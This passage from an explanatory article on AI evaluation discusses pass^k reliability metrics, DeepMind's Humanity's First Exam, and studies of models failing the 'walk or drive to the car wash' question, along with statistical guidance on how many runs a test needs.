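| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
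| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new status gave the models a better way to report what they had found, and by asking for a defect, it probably also made Opus 4.8 check for one, since most of that model's earlier failures hadn't mentioned the flaw at all. But three of the models also solved fewer valid problems, so a tester has to score both versions to see whether such a change helps overall.

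Opus 5 rejected 12 problems, which is puzzling because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the same prompt. The provider may have changed the model between runs, or the model's answers may vary more from run to run than they did across the first three.

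## Reliability on simple questions

Opus 5 was capable of rejecting nearly all of Yang and Wang's flawed problems, but it didn't do so reliably. A system is reliable on a question if it answers correctly every time someone asks the question or a close variant of it.

### At least one success, or no failures

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, while pass^k is the chance that all k are right. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for programs that handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k. A programmer who can test several attempts at a piece of code needs only one that works, so pass@k is the relevant measure. For customer service, pass^k is more relevant because each customer who asks for a refund gets whatever the program does the first time.

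If every try has the same chance p of being right, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a model that is right 97% of the time, this gives:

| Tries | At least one right | All right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 16 | practically 100% | 61.4% |

Real results usually differ from these because some questions are harder than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule:

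pass^k = E[θ^k] ≥ (E[θ])^k

Here θ is the chance of a right answer given what the k tries have in common, such as the question, and E is the average over those shared conditions. Suppose a model averages 97% on 100 questions. If it always fails the same three and always gets the others right, its pass^k is 97% for any k. If it has a 97% chance on every question, its pass^4 is 88.5%. A measured pass^k above p^k therefore suggests that the failures cluster on particular questions.

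If a model has average accuracy p and makes k independent tries at each question, its true rate of getting all k tries right can't be below p^k. A lower measurement is due to chance or to tries that influence each other. For groups of different questions, the true rate can be below p^k. Suppose each group has three questions that the model always gets right and one that it gets right 88% of the time. Its average accuracy is 97%, but its chance of answering all four questions correctly four times each is 0.88⁴, or 60.0%, slightly below 0.97¹⁶, or 61.4%.

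*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests models on auditing tasks, shows how much clustering can matter:

| Model | One try | All four right | All eight right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look equally good on one try. But when each task is tried eight times, GLM-5.2 solves about a sixth of the tasks every time, while Kimi K3 doesn't solve any task every time. A firm could give GLM-5.2 the tasks it always solves, but it would need to check everything Kimi K3 does.

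To estimate pass^k for one question, a tester makes n tries, counts the c right answers, and calculates

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five right answers in six tries, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. Simply raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 0.48, which is too high on average. The error shrinks with more tries. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the simpler formula with 20 tries per task, where 19 successes give 0.81 instead of 0.80.

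*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that testers should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. If a model always gets one question right and gets another right half the time, its pass^4 is (1 + 0.0625)/2, or 53%. Averaging the two success rates first gives 0.75⁴, or 32%.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a test around this kind of measure in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. In one question, the system sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word.

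The researchers started by collecting social-media posts about models failing at elementary tasks. They used these and other sources to assemble 500 trial questions, which they sorted into 23 basic abilities. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each of which had to meet three requirements:

1. It tests a single ability.
2. At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.
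3. It is easy to explain, people can solve it without expertise, and a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

Humanity's First Exam contains 136 families of questions, drawn from 321 seed questions. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. The main score, family pass^4, credits a model for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers sampled six answers to each question, without web search or code.

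Of the 18 models tested, the top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the lowest score among all the models was 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. The actual share was much higher, so its errors were concentrated in a few families.

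The top five also scored 100% on family pass@4, the exam's measure of what models can do at their best. The researchers call the difference between this score and family pass^4 the reliability gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. If one right answer to any of the four questions is enough, a model with only a 25% chance of being right on each try would pass 99% of the time. A large gap would then be weak evidence that a model can do everything in a family but does it inconsistently.

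### What the exam does not estimate

The researchers kept a seed only if some model had failed it, so the exam leaves out all the simple questions that the five models never got wrong, which may be the great majority. A score of 92.4% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is unreliable on 7.6% of the simple questions people ask.

The filter was fairly lenient. With five models and four tries each, a question that every model gets right 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of producing at least one failure. But the filter is more likely to keep questions that models occasionally get wrong, which are the ones most likely to widen the reliability gap. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel, while OpenAI had one. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the choice of seeds may have put Google and Anthropic at a slight disadvantage.

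The scores also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Each seed question was included only if at least three of four human raters got it right, and even on these selected questions the raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models. To compare reliability, researchers would have to give people all four variants several times, which is hard to do fairly because people would probably remember their earlier answers.

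The exam establishes that strong models sometimes fail at tasks they can usually do. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that mistakes about position, direction or paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. The exam has 316 questions with pictures and 228 without, and those with pictures produced about twice as many wrong answers per question.

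### Where is the car?

A question about washing a car became the best-known example of these failures. Somebody wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. This is much like a boxes puzzle with two entities and two places:

| Choice | Where the person ends up | Where the car ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | car wash | home |
| Drive | car wash | car wash |

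A system that keeps track of the car should answer "drive", because walking leaves the car at home. This is difficult because the question gives the distance but not the car's location. A reader has to infer the location and see that it matters more than the distance.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The person who posted it had tried four chat assistants, and all of them answered "walk". In the discussion that followed, some people linked the failure to the frame problem, an old AI problem about how a system can tell which unstated facts matter.

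Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported a larger test in February 2026. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models said "drive". Ten more tries with each model gave these results:

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Wunderlich works for Opper, which sells tools for improving models' answers and so has an interest in showing that those answers need improvement. But Opper published the data from every run. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, first gave the right answer, "drive", but its reason, that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, had nothing to do with where the car was. In the next ten tries, it made the same argument and said "walk" every time.

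Opper also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% of them said "drive". Only seven of the models did better. People had to pick one of two buttons, so some of the wrong answers may have been careless.

Others may have understood the question differently. "Walk" is a sensible answer if the car is already at the car wash, or if the person is going there to book an appointment. People also rarely ask about an obviously useless option, so a cooperative listener might assume there is some reason to consider walking.

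This ambiguity doesn't explain most of the models' errors, because their answers justified walking as efficient over a short distance, fuel-saving and better for the environment, and didn't mention that the car was already at the car wash. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) does describe answers that began to raise the possibility that the car might be parked near the car wash, but didn't develop it.

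### A right answer can be a habit too

A model that answers "drive" may have kept track of the car, or it may answer "drive" whatever the errand. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests which is true by changing the errand. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home, so a model that takes account of the car should answer "walk".

They first examined how distance affects the answer in seven open models. For each distance d, they calculated

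s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop. If a model treated the car's location as decisive, s would be negative at every distance to the car wash, and changing the distance would make little difference.

The two curves had much the same shape in every model. The need to bring the car lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, so the models treated it as one consideration among others. Six of the models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its s was +0.9, which is about a 71% chance of "walk". Subtracting 2.5, the model's average shift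 when the car was needed, gives −1.6, or about 17%.

To test more models, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one pair, the object is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, which changes whether somebody needs a vehicle. They define selectivity as

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is the chance that a model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when it is needed, and p_R is the chance that it chooses this option when it isn't. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

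| | Chosen when needed | Chosen when not needed | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but it also acted on requirements that weren't there. It came fourth of the ten models in this test, though it would have come first in an ordinary one. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most of their raters agreed, which also removed most of the ambiguity found in the original question.

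Models still did worst when an object had to be at the destination. When asked whether someone should walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to their car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. So the original failure wasn't limited to one badly worded question.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and refused to go along with it 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The researchers selected requests that had caused failures, so, as they point out, these scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

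Some models identified the problem but did the task anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of cases. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, the models often answered correctly, so many of the failures resemble semantic illusions.

### Four causes of similar mistakes

One model might miscount the letters in a word, and another might tell someone to walk to a car wash and leave the car at home. Both seem to lack common sense, but the errors can have quite different causes.

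When models miscount letters, the usual cause is how they receive text. A model may process "strawberry" as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which don't show their spelling. To count the r's, the model must have learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two, and then add them up. Counting the steaming mugs in a picture is a different problem, because the model has to separate the objects and decide which ones are steaming.

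Models that fail the car wash question, which requires no spelling or vision, do so because they give too little weight to an unstated requirement. Models can also make mistakes when a question resembles a well-known one but has a different answer. The car wash question is now famous enough to cause such mistakes, since a model that has learned to answer it with "drive" may give the same answer when asked about the gift card.

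A tester can distinguish these causes by removing one difficulty at a time:

| Suspected cause | Original question | Changed question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | How many r's are in "strawberry"? | The same, with spaces between the letters |
| Perception | How many mugs in the picture have no steam? | The same, with a written list of the mugs |
| Missing precondition | Walk or drive to wash the car? | The same, adding that the car is at home |
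| Familiar pattern | Walk or drive to the car wash for a gift card? | Walk or drive to a bookshop for a gift card? |

If removing the suspected cause of an error fixes the answer, the suspicion is probably right. If a model still miscounts letters with spaces between them, its difficulty is with counting. A question about the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign needs several such checks, because the model has to read the words, find the letters and identify their colours. A tester could type out the words and the colour of every letter. If the model still fails, it has a problem with something other than vision.

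Li and colleagues controlled for the extra length of the changed questions by comparing two kinds of addition of similar length. For example, they added either that the couch was far too heavy to carry or that it had a light grey cover. Additions of the first kind raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.16 more than additions of the second kind, which had almost no effect on any model.

### When longer reasoning helps

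Written reasoning helps with letter counting because the model can spell the word out. Each letter then appears as a separate token, and the model can count them one by one.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning brought far smaller gains on visual perception than on text and symbols. This is probably because the reasoning starts from activations the model has already computed from the picture. If those activations don't distinguish two overlapping mugs, more reasoning won't help the model tell them apart.

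Tools that let a model crop or enlarge the picture could supply the missing detail, but using them more doesn't guarantee better answers. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% versus 59%).

When a question has a hidden requirement, the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. A model can write a long comparison of fuel and walking times without addressing where the car will be. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, and selectivity changed by no more than 0.013, though the instruction may have added little because some of these models reason before answering anyway.

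Asking for the right kind of reasoning can also backfire. When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, it chose the demanding option much more often when it wasn't needed, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test using only questions like the original would not have shown this, because the score on those hardly changed.

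### How much the test settings matter

The text around a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question with a set of reasoning instructions called STAR. With only those instructions, the model gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 tries of a follow-up test. When the same instructions were inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

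Scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests also vary with how the questions are presented. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested models on the 2,365 four-option school science questions in ARC-Easy. They combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options, then ran all 16 versions with no solved examples and with two, for a total of 32 configurations. Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B without examples, but 16.6 points lower with them.

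Averaging these results would put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal. The format of the examples caused Llama's drop, which disappeared when the researchers presented the examples as earlier turns in a chat. Llama's lower score is therefore a poor measure of its science knowledge. Both models are small and old, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

These models gave identical answers whenever the researchers repeated the same prompt, because the scoring involved no random choice. But a system that always answers the same prompt the same way can still change its answer when someone reorders the options. To test its reliability, a tester has to vary the wording as well as repeat the question.

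Li and Ni also measured how well one configuration shows which questions are hard for a model. They use a scale on which 1 means that the differences between questions contain no noise from the choice of configuration. No model scored above 0.65. If one configuration scores ρ, the average of K configurations scores

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Starting from 0.65, four configurations give 0.88 and all 16 give 0.97.

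### How many runs are enough

A model that is right only 74% of the time will still score ten out of ten in about one test out of 20. The five perfect scores in the car wash test therefore don't establish that those models would always say "drive". GPT-5's score of seven out of ten is even less precise. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which is too wide a range to establish that it matches the human rate of 71.5%.

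If a model makes no mistakes in n independent tries, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is at least p when pⁿ is no more than 0.05. The number of tries needed rises quickly:

| Rate to establish | Right answers needed in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply to one question in one wording. To make a claim about a whole kind of question, the tester also needs many different questions, which usually matter more than extra tries. With 136 question families, a score of 85.8% on Humanity's First Exam has a margin of error of about six points either way. Sampling 60 answers to each question instead of six would barely reduce the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from which families are in the exam. Halving it would take about four times as many families.
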